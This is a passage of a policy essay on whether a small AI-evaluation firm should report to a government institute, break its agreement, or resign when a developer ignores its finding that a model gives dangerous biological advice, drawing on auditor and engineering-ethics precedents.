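The firm should report anyway if it can find an office able to act before the launch. It will break its agreement by doing so, and may lose a client or a lawsuit. The comparison above leaves out these losses, which are serious for a small firm. But the developer has had a week to show that the finding is wrong or that the filters work, and it has refused even to test them. The head of the firm should make this decision, not the tester alone.

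A government institute that already has access to the model would be the best recipient, because it can run its own test. The firm can leave out the transcript at first and send only the model's name, the launch date, the general nature of the danger, the biologist's conclusion and the developer's response. It also tells the developer that it is making the report. If nobody at the institute responds by the next morning, the firm calls a second office.

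Had the firm resigned instead, it would have lost its chance of a retest and protected nobody. That is why an auditor who resigns under Section 10A still has to report. According to EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, NSPE's code similarly instructed engineers to notify the authorities as well as withdraw if their clients insisted on substandard plans. If the developer launches the model despite the government's concerns, however, the firm should resign so that the developer can't cite an ongoing evaluation as reassurance.

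The firm could then announce that it had stopped work on the model before the launch and that nobody should treat its tests as evidence of safety, though the agreement may forbid even that. The statement would not reveal the finding, but readers would probably guess that the problem was hacking, since the firm is known for testing hacking capabilities. This wrong guess would keep attackers from learning about the biological danger, but it could lead customers to look for the wrong problem.

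Under the rules GAO described in 2003, a public company whose auditor resigned had five business days to file a public form disclosing certain disagreements and unresolved concerns. If AI developers had to file a similar form whenever an evaluator left, readers would not have to guess why the evaluator had left, though the form would need to leave out dangerous details.

If the institute instead persuades the developer to postpone the launch for a week, tests the model and finds that the model's advice was useless, the firm should tell both the institute and the developer in writing that its warning was wrong. The firm knew when it decided to report that there was a 40% chance its warning would be wrong. The launch was delayed unnecessarily, and the developer may never hire the firm again.
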